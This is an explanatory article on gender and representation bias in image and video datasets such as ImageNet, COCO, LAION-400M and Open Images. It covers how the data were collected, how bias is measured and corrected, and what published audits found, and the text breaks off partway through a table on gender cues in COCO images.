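# Gender and Representation Bias in Image and Video Datasets, and How It Reaches Vision Systems

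## How images and videos become training data, and what representation bias means

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. Vision systems sort photographs, recognise faces, tag products and write captions, and newer ones generate pictures or video from a line of text. Engineers develop these abilities through training rather than programming them by hand. They gather a dataset of examples, often millions of them, and run a procedure that adjusts the system until its output fits the examples.

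Much of the material in image and video datasets comes from photo-sharing sites, stock libraries, films, advertisements and ordinary web pages. Some groups appear there less often than others, and women and men often appear in different roles. A dataset has representation bias when how often a group appears, or how it is shown, differs from a stated baseline, such as an equal split or the group's share of the population. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the training data under-represents part of the target population and the model then generalises badly to that part. The wider sense lets an auditor (someone who systematically counts or tests for differences between groups) describe a skew before anyone knows whether it causes harm.

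### From a web page to a dataset

A lawsuit put on public record how one photograph entered a dataset. The German photographer Robert Kneschke had a picture on the website of a stock agency, which licenses ready-made photographs to publishers and advertisers. The site prohibited automated downloading, but LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, downloaded the picture while assembling more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. A Hamburg court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reported that a higher court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

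LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset built in much the same way, shows most clearly what happens to such a picture. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out the images that came with alt-text, the short description that a site owner attaches to an image for people who use screen readers. Their software downloaded each image, threw out files under 5 kilobytes and descriptions under five characters, and removed duplicates. No one labeled the images by hand, so the alt-text serves as the label. It can be a poor label. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, note that about a fifth of the images on the home pages of the million most popular websites have no alt-text, and that many site owners write it to rank higher in search engines. The label for a stock photograph of a woman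 at a desk may therefore be closer to a sales line than to a description.

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to remove texts that did not match their images. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the lists all have the same length. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, making each image's embedding more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of other texts. The trained model can then be used to compare any new image and text. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They published a table of links, texts and scores, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them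 again from the original sites.

The filter is itself a machine-learning model, with whatever associations it learned from its own training data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that OpenAI never released that data and that most open copies of CLIP rely on LAION's collections instead. Hong and colleagues repeated the filtering step on 12.8 million image-text pairs from a similar dataset, keeping the best-scoring 30%. Pairs from stock-photo sites passed most often, at a rate 20 percentage points above the next category. Images of men already outnumbered images of women, and the filter increased that gap. They caution that the gap may have grown because some sites write better alt-text and also show more of one group.

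Older datasets, by contrast, relied on people to check the images. ImageNet's builders took nouns from the dictionary database WordNet and entered them into image search engines. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search word became each picture's proposed label before anyone looked at the picture. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then only had to confirm that the picture contained the thing. The search engine's ranking therefore determined which pictures could enter the dataset as "nurses" or "bakers".

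### The datasets that recur, and what "commercial" covers

Six datasets turn up throughout the research on this subject.

- ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs under some 21,800 concepts. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the smaller benchmark of 1,000 categories drawn from it, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means a model trained on the 2012 edition of that benchmark.
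- COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, introduced, consists of 328,000 everyday scenes, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects of 91 types.
- Open Images has 9.2 million Flickr photographs under a licence that allows anyone to share and adapt them, as *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) sets out.
- CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for visible attributes such as hair colour.
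- LAION-400M is the set of 400 million web images with alt-text whose construction appears above.
- Kinetics is a video dataset. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, cut clips of about ten seconds from YouTube videos for 400 human actions, and the edition that Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, describe has 700 actions with at least 700 clips each.

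Some of these datasets are old by the field's standards but still in use. *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) still presents ImageNet and COCO.

The way dataset builders searched for images and videos shaped which people and objects appear together. Lin and colleagues wanted cluttered, natural scenes, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" rather than for dogs alone. These searches returned objects in context, including people using them. Kay and colleagues matched YouTube titles against their list of actions, then located the action within each video using image classifiers built from users' behaviour on Google Image Search. They included a clip only after three of up to five crowd workers had confirmed the action.

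In this subject, "commercial" can describe media made or licensed for sale, such as films, advertisements and stock photographs, or datasets that companies use in products, whoever took the pictures. An amateur's holiday snapshot on Flickr may well become commercial in the second sense even though it was not made or licensed for sale. Datasets and models can also contribute to commercial products despite their makers' stated limits on use. OpenAI's documentation for CLIP put all deployed use out of scope, and LAION said its data was not ready for commercial purposes. Yet Hong and colleagues name Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, image generators with tens of millions of users each, as products of training on data that went through the CLIP filter.

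### From a dataset to a product

Suppose a company wants software that tags people in photographs by occupation. The simplest approach is to train a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list. For each photograph, the training program compares the model's prediction with the photograph's label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction slightly closer to the label. After many passes through the photographs, the model relies on visual cues that predict the labels, such as a stethoscope for "doctor". If most doctors in the data are men, it may also use short hair as a cue for "doctor".

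Companies seldom need to train a model from scratch. They can take a pretrained model, which someone has already trained on a large general dataset, and train it further on a smaller dataset of their own, a step called fine-tuning. The model learns most of what it can recognise from the general dataset, and the smaller one adapts it to the task. Kay and colleagues built Kinetics partly for pretraining, having seen how well models trained on ImageNet could be reused for other tasks. A company can even use CLIP without fine-tuning, by writing sentences such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse" and assigning each picture to the sentence whose embedding is nearest to the picture's.

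A stock photograph can therefore influence a product whose makers never saw it. It may have passed through a web crawl and a filter into the training data of a pretrained model, and the product, called the downstream system, is built on that model. The carry-over of a dataset's skew into the downstream system is called bias transfer, and how much carries over is an empirical question. In *A survey on bias in visual datasets*, Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) trace an image from the real world through the camera, editing, publication and collection to the algorithm. They also point out that generated pictures go back onto the web, where the next crawl can collect them.

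### Four forms of bias

The simplest form of representation bias is having too few people from a group. Fabbrizzi and colleagues cite the face dataset IJB-A, in which darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. Counting women without separating them by skin tone would have hidden part of that gap.

Researchers use the term association bias when a group appears with certain activities, objects or words more often than its overall share predicts. In COCO, the standard example, kitchen objects are associated more with women than with men. This bias can exist even in a dataset that shows as many women as men, since most of the women might be shown in kitchens.

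A third form of bias is different portrayal in the same role. In a 2015 study of Google's image search, discussed by Fabbrizzi and colleagues, Kay, Matuszek and Munson found that women in the results for construction workers were more likely to appear in an unprofessional or sexualised way. A count of who does what would miss this difference, because it would record each of them only as a female construction worker. It remains unclear whether the search algorithm produced the difference or indexed pages that already had it. Portrayal can also differ in subtler ways. In news photographs that Archer and colleagues examined in 1983, men's faces were more prominent relative to their bodies than women's.

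Labels can also be biased. *Fairness Testing* (2022) summarises work by Chen and Joo, who checked the labels in facial expression datasets against facial action units, which record the movements of particular muscles. They found that the mismatch between the labels and the action units differed between women and men, especially for happiness and anger. A model trained on such data can reproduce the labels perfectly and still misclassify people's expressions.

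Gender labels in image and video datasets usually record perceived gender, which an annotator or a model assigns from appearance, nearly always as one of two options. They rarely record how people identify, so *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) calls most such annotations proxies. Percentages of "women" and "men" in this literature are therefore percentages of people whom an annotator or a model perceived as women and men.

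Fabbrizzi and colleagues use three categories instead of the four listed above. Their "selection bias" covers both missing people and skewed associations that arise from the choice of images, "framing bias" covers portrayal, and "label bias" covers errors and badly defined categories. The four-way division is useful because the remedies differ. Adding photographs of women helps with a shortage of women, but new photographs from the same stock library may well repeat its associations and poses.

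### Two kinds of harm

A skewed dataset causes harm through the systems built with it. One kind of harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others, for instance when a face recognition system confuses members of one group more often. In 2020 the New York Times reported the wrongful arrest of a Black American after a face recognition error, though Fabbrizzi and colleagues say nobody knows whether biased data caused that error.

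The other kind of harm is demeaning or stereotyped depiction, which a system may produce even when it works as designed. A search for "feminism" on a well-known stock-photo site once returned a picture of a woman apparently about to cut off a man's head. If an image generator draws every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man, no single picture is wrong, and the harm is visible only across many pictures. Sometimes both harms occur together. Hong and colleagues cite tests in which CLIP misclassified images of Black people as non-human more often than images of other groups, which is both inaccurate and demeaning.

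Neither harm follows automatically from a skew in the data. In a preliminary check of Kinetics, Kay and colleagues found little evidence that the classifier did worse on the rarer gender in actions performed mostly by men or mostly by women. It correctly classified every clip of women playing poker, an action with more male players. They guessed that it could rely on objects and movements rather than on what the players looked like. This was a small check by the dataset's own makers, but it is a reason to test the system as well as measure the skew in its data.

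### The choice of baseline

The claim "women are under-represented in this dataset" is incomplete without a point of comparison, because the same count can be too low by one standard and too high by another. In a hypothetical example, an auditor sorts people into four groups. One group makes up 10% of a country's population and 4% of its doctors, and accounts for 10% of the dataset's photographs of doctors. That share is 15 percentage points below an equal split of 25% per group, matches the group's share of the population, and is two and a half times its share of actual doctors.

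For gender, the first two baselines are nearly the same because women are about half of most populations, so the main disagreement is over using job statistics. Job statistics can show that a dataset exaggerates an existing imbalance. If women hold a fifth of the jobs in an occupation but appear in a twentieth of its pictures, they are more underrepresented in the pictures than in the occupation itself. Job statistics are poorly suited to other purposes because they reflect social inequalities that a dataset can pass on. Fabbrizzi and colleagues trace COCO's link between women and kitchens to the way societies divide paid work from housework and care, and a dataset that matched employment figures exactly would still pass that division on to every model trained on it.

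A dataset that matches population shares can also contain too few examples of a small group. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 60 in which pregnant people make up 5%. Even if random sampling reproduces that share perfectly, the model has few cases to learn from and is likely to be less reliable for pregnant people. A system that has to work for a small group may therefore need far more examples than the group's population share would supply. Klare and colleagues, in 2012 work cited by Fabbrizzi and colleagues, suggested that some groups may be harder to recognise even after balanced training, because hairstyles or make-up vary more within them.

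Some studies need another baseline. To see what the CLIP filter did, Hong and colleagues compared the surviving pairs with the unfiltered pool rather than with the census or an equal split. Software can do the counting for any of these comparisons, but people must choose which one to make. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a tool that searches a dataset for skewed patterns in its objects, people and places. They leave the user, who knows the cultural and historical setting, to decide which patterns are a problem.

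## Ways to measure who appears in a dataset and how

To compare a dataset with a baseline, auditors need to count the women and men in it, but most photographs come with no record of who they show. Auditors can ask the people pictured, have annotators judge gender from the images, search captions for words such as "woman", or run a classifier that predicts gender. These methods differ in cost and do not all measure the same thing.

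### Where gender labels come from

Only self-report records how people identify. It requires reaching them and getting their consent, which nobody can do for millions of strangers in a web crawl. Researchers therefore use it mostly for small test sets such as FHIBE, which records the pronouns its participants gave. *Gender in Pixels* (Beretta, 2024), a review of 65 papers, adds that self-reported data is expensive and often too clean, lacking the clutter of everyday photographs. For *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker collected 2,450 faces from Instagram posts in which people had labelled their own gender. People who announce their gender in public are a self-selected group, so a collection like this is better for testing a classifier than for estimating how common any group is.

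Annotators can label any picture that visibly shows a person, usually for a small fee. They record the gender they perceive, and later users of the dataset seldom learn what instructions the annotators had. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) read the documentation of 92 image databases for facial analysis and found that the vast majority did not explain how the gender labels were assigned.

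Captions take even less work, because someone has already written them. The gender labels that Wang and colleagues use for COCO come from a 2017 rule by Zhao and colleagues. An image counts as male if at least one of its captions contains "man" and none contains "woman", and as female in the opposite case. The rule leaves out images whose captions mention both, or only a "person" or a "skier". It also depends on a word list, and such lists become outdated. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) give the example of disability terms, where a list made today would probably differ from one made thirty years ago.

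Annotators and caption writers sometimes guess a person's gender. Wang and colleagues picked out people whose gender was hard to judge because the figure covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or face-detection software found no face. In COCO, 77% of them had a male label, as did 69% in a random subset of Open Images. Male labels were 4.5 times as common as female ones in outdoor transport scenes, but only 1.2 times as common in shopping and dining scenes. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators default to "male" and take cues from the surroundings. These figures don't establish how many labels are wrong, since men may outnumber women among distant figures at a bus depot, and hair or clothes may indicate the gender of someone whose face is hidden. But if annotators use the surroundings to infer gender, their labels are a poor basis for measuring how gender and surroundings are related.

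For a dataset the size of LAION-400M, a classifier is the only practical choice. Díaz and colleagues warn that any measure computed from a classifier's output can reflect the classifier's own biases. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) quotes one of the few comparisons of classifier output with people's descriptions of themselves, in which An and Weber ran face-analysis software on Twitter users whose profiles contained words such as "mother" or "dad". The software labelled 82% of 2,433 women as female and 86% of 2,033 men as male. Some profile pictures probably show somebody else, such as a child, so not every mismatch is the software's error. Another paper that Keyes examined cited the software's average confidence score for gender, about 95%, as a sign of reliability, but that score is not an independent check on the predictions because the same model produces both.

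Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested five commercial gender classifiers on faces from Instagram. The classifiers were consistently less accurate for transgender people, and none could return a non-binary label. Two systems gave different genders for Scheuerman, who is a man, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019).

### The dispute over inferring gender from appearance

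Keyes objects to automatic gender recognition, however accurate it becomes. Of 58 research papers on the subject, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as visible in the body. In one paper, researchers wrote that they suspected a picture their software had tagged as female showed a man in a wig, and did not consider that the person might be trans. A system built on such assumptions is likely to misclassify trans people more often than others, and it cannot classify a non-binary person correctly.

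In some proposed uses, those errors would harm people. Keyes describes plans for access systems that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom, and for billboards that show cars to men and dresses to women. A wrong guess by the billboard is insulting, but a wrong guess by the bathroom system could bring security staff or the police.

Scheuerman and his colleagues want companies to drop gender classification and use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" instead. Beretta also argues against predicting gender from visual cues, and asks whether adding non-binary categories would help the people concerned or expose them to more surveillance. Erasing gender cues from the person in the picture is not enough either. Beretta cites 2023 work by Meister and colleagues, who found such cues throughout the content and context of images.

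Auditors reply that stereotypes act on perceived gender. Someone who scrolls past a stock photograph of a cook sees a person who looks like a woman and never learns how that person identifies. A model trained on the photograph has only the pixels and the caption. Perceived gender is therefore the right thing to count when testing whether a dataset ties a feminine appearance to kitchens, because self-reported gender would measure something else. An audit that recorded only "long hair" could not detect this pattern.

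The reply seems sound for counts of this kind, and Beretta also favours the notion of perceived gender. But a count of perceived women and men doesn't show whether trans or non-binary people appear in the dataset, and auditors often have no way to find out. In Beretta's review, the most common reason for leaving non-binary people out was that the task, often an audit of an existing model or dataset, made including them impractical (12 papers), followed by a lack of data (7). Sorting everyone into two groups also does some harm because it reinforces the idea that there are only two, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The harm to individuals that Keyes describes arises mainly when a label stays attached to someone's picture, where a later user can act on it or train a gender classifier with it, so an auditor who publishes only totals avoids most of that harm.

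### Shares, ratios and associations

Díaz and colleagues divide dataset analysis into three questions: who is in the dataset, what is in it, and how the two are associated. For example, an invented dataset has 1,000 images with one person in each, and 400 of them show women. Of the 100 images labeled "cooking", 67 show women.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share | images of women ÷ all images | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
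| Ratio to a baseline | women's share ÷ baseline share (here an equal split) | 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8 |
| Women's share within a label | cooking images of women ÷ all cooking images | 67 ÷ 100 = 67% |
| Pointwise mutual information | ln (share within the label ÷ overall share) | ln (67% ÷ 40%) = 0.52 |

Women are scarce in this dataset and still make up two thirds of the cooks. Setting the 67% against an equal split would understate the link, because if cooking had nothing to do with gender, only 40 of the 100 cooking images would show women. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, makes this comparison with chance. Its general formula, with P for the proportion of all images, is

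PMI(woman, cooking) = ln [ P(woman and cooking) ÷ (P(woman) × P(cooking)) ].

For women and cooking, the PMI is ln [0.067 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1)], or ln 1.675, which gives the 0.52 in the table. A PMI of zero means that the two occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often. For men, the PMI is ln (33% ÷ 60%), or −0.60. The gap between the two figures is 1.11, which is also the logarithm of the ratio between the share of images of women that show cooking (16.75%) and the share of images of men that do (5.5%).

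When an auditor ranks thousands of labels by how strongly they lean towards one gender, the ranking depends heavily on the formula. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) compared ten measures on Open Images, using labels that a classifier had predicted. The top 100 labels by PMI gap were all fairly rare, each appearing on between 15 and 10,551 images. "Dido flip", a hairstyle on 140 images, came first among the labels that leaned towards women. They also ranked labels by subtracting one rate from the other, which in the invented example gives 16.75% − 5.5%, or 11.25 percentage points. Every label in that top 100 appeared on at least 6,104 images, and the list for women included "happiness" and "fashion".

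Rare labels tend to get extreme PMI scores because small counts are noisy. Suppose 15 images in the invented dataset carry the label "apron", 14 of women and one of a man. The apron rate for women is then 21 times the rate for men. If an annotator relabels one of the women as a man, the ratio falls below 10. In principle, the PMI gap does not depend on how common a label is, but with thousands of rare labels, some will reach extreme ratios by chance.

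Aka and colleagues recommend a normalised version, which divides PMI by −ln P(woman and cooking) so the result lies between −1 and 1. In the example, it is 0.52 ÷ 2.70, or 0.19, for women and −0.18 for men. On Open Images, this version ranked both rare labels, such as "Dido flip", and common ones, such as "long hair" (56,832 images), near the top. This makes the list more useful, though nobody has a true ranking to test it against. The lists reflect the classifier as well as the photographs, because a classifier can strengthen links it learned in training (bias amplification).

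### What label errors do to the count

Suppose a classifier now labels the 1,000 images, recognising women correctly 90% of the time and men 98% of the time. It finds 360 of the 400 women and mislabels 12 of the 600 men as women. It therefore counts 372 women, or 37.2% of the dataset, when the true share is 40%.

When the error rates are known, the correction is simple:

true share = (measured share − error rate for men) ÷ (recognition rate for women − error rate for men).

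With these numbers, the true share is (37.2% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 40%. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way. To learn the error rates, an auditor needs more accurate labels for a random sample of the same dataset, because rates measured on tidy portraits may not hold for street scenes. Mistakes in the rates carry over into the result. If the classifier recognised only 85% of women, the same measured share would imply a true share of 42.4%. The result also becomes less reliable as the classifier gets closer to guessing, because the divisor shrinks.

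The correction fixes the totals but not the individual labels. It also requires a definition of "correct", such as agreement with self-report or with a panel of annotators, and the same classifier can have different error rates under these two definitions.

Measurement errors distort associations between gender and activity in a different way. The table applies four sets of error rates to the invented dataset. The last column shows women's measured share of the cooking images divided by their measured share of all images.

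| Labeller | Women, all images | Women, cooking images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 40.0% | 67.0% | 1.68 |
| Recognises 90% of women, 98% of men | 37.2% | 61.0% | 1.64 |
| Recognises 82% of women, 86% of men | 41.2% | 59.6% | 1.45 |
| 90% and 98%, but the reverse in cooking images | 38.0% | 69.0% | 1.81 |

The third row uses the rates that An and Weber found on Twitter and treats every miss as a label of the other gender. This labeller is the least accurate of the four, but it comes closer to the true overall share than the classifier in the second row because its errors in the two directions nearly cancel. The link between women and cooking still weakens from 1.68 to 1.45, so an overall share that looks right doesn't prove that the associations are right.

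In the last row, the labeller is biased towards "woman" in kitchen images, which makes the measured association stronger than the real one. Wang and colleagues think people are similarly biased towards "man" when the image shows a sports field. An auditor can correct for this too, by estimating the error rates separately for cooking images, but that requires a checked sample for every label of interest, which soon becomes expensive.

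### REVISE: objects, people and geography

Shares and associations don't capture how people are portrayed. REVISE, a tool by Wang and colleagues, measures all three. A user supplies images with any existing annotations, and the tool calculates the statistics those annotations allow.

An object-level analysis measures how often each type of object occurs, how much of the image it fills, and what appears beside it. In COCO, a person appears in 43% of images with food overall, but in 15% of those with broccoli and 55% of those with cake.

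The measures for people start with prominence. In COCO, men fill on average 27% of the image and women 14%, and men stand closer to the centre. If labellers tend to call tiny figures male, that habit pulls the men's average down, so the real difference may be larger. Another measure estimates whether someone is using an object or merely near it:

distance = distance between the centres of person and object ÷ √(area of person × area of object).

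Dividing the distance by size roughly corrects for depth, because things far from the camera look both smaller and closer together. In Open Images, women and men appeared with organs (the musical instrument) about equally often, but their distances from the organs differed because the men tended to be playing, while the women were often just in the same room. Wang and colleagues checked the measure by hand for six kinds of object. It distinguished use from mere presence with an accuracy between 67%, for balls and tables, and 88%, for guitars. They chose the cut-off distances using the same examples, so accuracy on new pictures is probably lower.

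The tool also trains a simple classifier to tell pictures of women from pictures of men when both contain the same object. If the classifier can do this from the background scene, the settings differ. In Open Images pictures with a "sports uniform", men tended to be playing outdoor sports such as baseball, while women were more often indoors or in swimsuits.

For geography, REVISE counts images by country and compares the tags used for each country. It also uses the language of tags and captions to estimate whether locals or visitors took the pictures. In YFCC100m, a collection of about 100 million Flickr items, visitors appear to have taken most of the pictures for around 47% of the countries. This estimate is imperfect because a local photographer may well write in English. Combining geography with the measures for people reveals gaps that neither shows alone. Among COCO images with known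 locations, 85.5% of those showing lighter-skinned people and 58.2% of those showing darker-skinned people came from North America and Europe. A model trained on COCO would therefore learn what darker-skinned people look like mainly from images from North America and Europe.

### Extra choices in video

With video, an auditor must also choose what to count. For example, an invented ten-minute cooking programme features one man and two women. The man is on screen for eight minutes and speaks for six. The women always appear together, in 36 five-second shots totalling three minutes, and each speaks for one minute. A dataset builder cuts the programme into 60 ten-second clips, and each of the women's shots happens to fall in a different clip.

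| Unit | Calculation | Figure for women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 of 3 people | 67% |
| Clips | 36 of 60 clips show a woman | 60% |
| Screen time | 6 of 14 person-minutes | 43% |
| Frames | 3 of 10 minutes show a woman | 30% |
| Speaking time | 2 of 8 minutes of speech | 25% |

All five figures are correct, yet they support opposite conclusions. Two of them also need a matching figure for the other gender, because a clip or a frame can show both. In this example, the man appears in 80% of the frames.

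The best unit of measurement depends on what the auditor wants to know. An action classifier trained on short clips with one label each treats every clip as one example, so the relevant figure is the share of clips that include women. If the auditor wants to know who gets the leading part, screen time and speaking time are more informative than a count of people, which gives a presenter and a passer-by the same weight.

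Each unit also has its own sources of error. To count people, an auditor must recognise the same person from one shot to the next. Frames are easy to count, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so thousands of them may hold no more information than a few photographs. One long video of one man can therefore outweigh dozens of short videos. A classifier that works frame by frame may also label the same person female in one frame and male in the next. Software that tracks a person through a shot can apply the majority label to every frame, although that label can be wrong too. Auditors measure speaking time from the soundtrack, and unless they match voices to faces, they must rely on the perceived gender of each voice. Narrators who never appear on screen count towards speaking time but not towards the other measures.

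## What audits of image datasets have found

Men outnumber women in most image datasets where researchers have counted both, often by about two to one. Some audits also examine which objects and settings appear with each gender, or how annotators judged the people in the pictures.

### ImageNet in 2020

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, audited the 1,000-category benchmark drawn from ImageNet. Most of its categories are objects and animals, so many of the people appear only incidentally, such as someone holding a trombone or walking a dog. The people had not been labelled by gender or age, so Prabhu and Birhane used face-analysis software to estimate both. The InsightFace toolkit detected about 101,000 people in 83,436 images. It classified 73,746 of them as men, with an estimated mean age of 33.2, and 26,840 as women, with an estimated mean age of 25.6. Women were 27% of the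 people it classified by gender.

To test how much such estimates depend on the software, Prabhu and Birhane compared InsightFace with another model, DEX, category by category. The models' estimates matched closely for the number of people (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), less closely for gender (0.72) and least for age (0.57). The age gap is therefore the least reliable of these results. The gender gap is too large for ordinary misclassification to explain. If half of these people had been women, InsightFace would have had to classify almost half of the women as men while classifying every man correctly. The comparison still can't rule out that InsightFace missed more women's faces than men's.

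Later auditors have tried to account for the software's errors in their analysis. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, propose a statistical test that allows for the classifier's mistakes when comparing groups. They tried it on 1,500 CelebA portraits and 10,000 computer-generated faces, which three people had also labelled by hand.

The objects pictured with women and men in ImageNet also followed gender stereotypes. Among musical instruments, the harp, cello, oboe, flute and violin were most skewed towards women, and the drum, banjo, trombone, trumpet and saxophone towards men. Men were more common beside working and herding dogs than beside toy breeds.

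Prabhu and Birhane also objected that none of the people had consented to being in the dataset and that some of the pictures were degrading. They used software that scores images for sexual content to shortlist about 7,000 images, which five volunteers checked by hand. The volunteers agreed unanimously on 61 images that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or had been taken up skirts or on beaches without the subject's knowledge. Most came from categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", where the people were mainly young women. Prabhu and Birhane were able to identify some of the women, including teachers and academics, with a reverse image search engine. The 61 images are a tiny part of a dataset of more than a million, but that does little to reduce the harm to anyone recognisable in them.

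They also objected to the labels. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which includes insults, and ImageNet's team had already judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories for people potentially offensive. Tiny Images, a dataset of 80 million pictures that also used WordNet, had a racial slur as a category. Its creators withdrew the dataset after the press covered a draft of the audit.

### Women's share in five datasets

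Two further datasets, Visual Genome and ManyNames, record the words people use for what they see. Visual Genome has 108,000 images in which crowd workers outlined and labelled the objects and people. ManyNames takes 25,000 of those images, each with one object or person outlined, and records the names that about 31 people gave it. *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) counted the words "woman", "girl", "man" and "boy" in both datasets.

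The COCO share below comes from *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), in which Meister, Zhao and colleagues inferred gender from the captions. The Open Images share comes from *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), in which Schumann, Ricco and colleagues had annotators relabel the people in 100,000 of the dataset's images, a subset known as MIAP.

| Dataset | What the auditors counted | Women and girls | Men and boys |
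|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Faces, with gender from a classifier | 27% | 73% |
| COCO | Images, with gender from captions | 31% | 69% |
| Visual Genome | Outlined people, with gender from labels | 33% | 67% |
| Open Images (MIAP) | Outlined people, with gender from annotators | 37% | 63% |
| ManyNames | Gendered names that people gave | 48% | 52% |

These percentages leave out people without a recorded gender, including the 40% of people in MIAP whose gender annotators marked as "unknown."

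Three of the table's five rows describe overlapping collections of Flickr photographs, because Visual Genome's images also belong to COCO and ManyNames is a subset of Visual Genome. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from who was using Flickr around 2010, though they had no data on the photographers. LAION-400M, which came from the wider web, is also skewed. About 42% of the outlined people in it are men and 35% are women, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025).

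ManyNames is nearly gender-balanced, though its builders did not intend this. They limited the number of images per category to get a variety of things to name, which reduced the share of the most common categories. Adult women slightly outnumber adult men (39.7% to 37.9%), and the remaining gap in favor of males comes from children, with 14.4% boys and 7.9% girls.

### How a labelling procedure lost people

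Schumann and colleagues relabelled Open Images because the original procedure had left some people without bounding boxes. A classifier first proposed labels for each image, such as "person", "woman" or "suit", and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Other annotators then drew boxes around the things with confirmed labels, but only for the most specific label. If the classifier proposed "person" and "woman" but never "man", annotators boxed the women but not the men. One wedding photograph has a box around the bride but not the groom, and a photograph of soldiers has no box around the woman in uniform.

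The new annotators drew boxes around everyone they could see and recorded perceived gender and age separately. They added boxes to about 30% of the images. The relabelled set has 32% more boxes than the original for people who look feminine and 21% more for people who look masculine, so the old procedure had missed proportionally more women. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the word "girl" may be partly responsible, because English speakers use it for females of any age. If the classifier proposed "girl" but not "woman" for a picture of an adult, an annotator who rejected "girl" could leave her without any label.

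Relabelling raised the share of women only slightly, from 35% to 37%. Annotators placed only 9,023 people in the oldest of three age groups, compared with 233,674 in the middle one. The sample is limited to images in which the original procedure had found at least one person.

### Women who play sports

In sport, both the pictures and the words are skewed. Harrison and colleagues examined the ManyNames images for which at least one annotator had used a sporting name, such as "surfer", and at least one had used a gendered name, such as "woman". Only 30% of the athletes were women or girls, whereas women made up 44% of US college athletes in 2019 and 45% of the adults who took part in sport in England in 2020.

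People also named male and female athletes differently. On average, 46% of the names for men and boys mentioned the sport, against 35% for women and girls. For one picture of a woman surfing, 16 people wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer". For a man surfing, 24 wrote "surfer" and 6 wrote "man". A model trained on these names reproduced the gap, with 49% for men and 37% for women. The model's gap was not measurably wider than the one in the human names, but the test had only 89 images.

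Harrison and colleagues conclude that people are less inclined to see a sportswoman as an athlete. That may be right, but their statistical model includes only gender, so it can't rule out the effect of other differences between the photographs of women and men. If the photographs of men more often show them in mid-action, or playing sports with a familiar name for the player, people would write "surfer" or "goalie" more often for them whatever they thought of women in sport. Comparing women and men who play the same sport in similar poses would help to settle the question.

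### Cues to gender throughout the image

At least in COCO, images labelled female and images labelled male have different backgrounds. Meister and colleagues studied what they call gender artifacts, visual cues correlated with gender labels. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, then retrained it on images with parts removed and checked how well it still did. If it can predict gender from the background alone, the backgrounds must differ between the groups.

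Each classifier's score is its AUC, the chance that, given one random image with each gender label, it rates the female-labelled image as more likely to be female. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

| What the classifier received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact shape blanked out | 79.6% |
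| A list of the objects in the image | 75.4% |
| The person's white silhouette on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| A white rectangle in the person's place, on black | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue of the image | 58.0% |
| The position of the person's centre | 51.5% |

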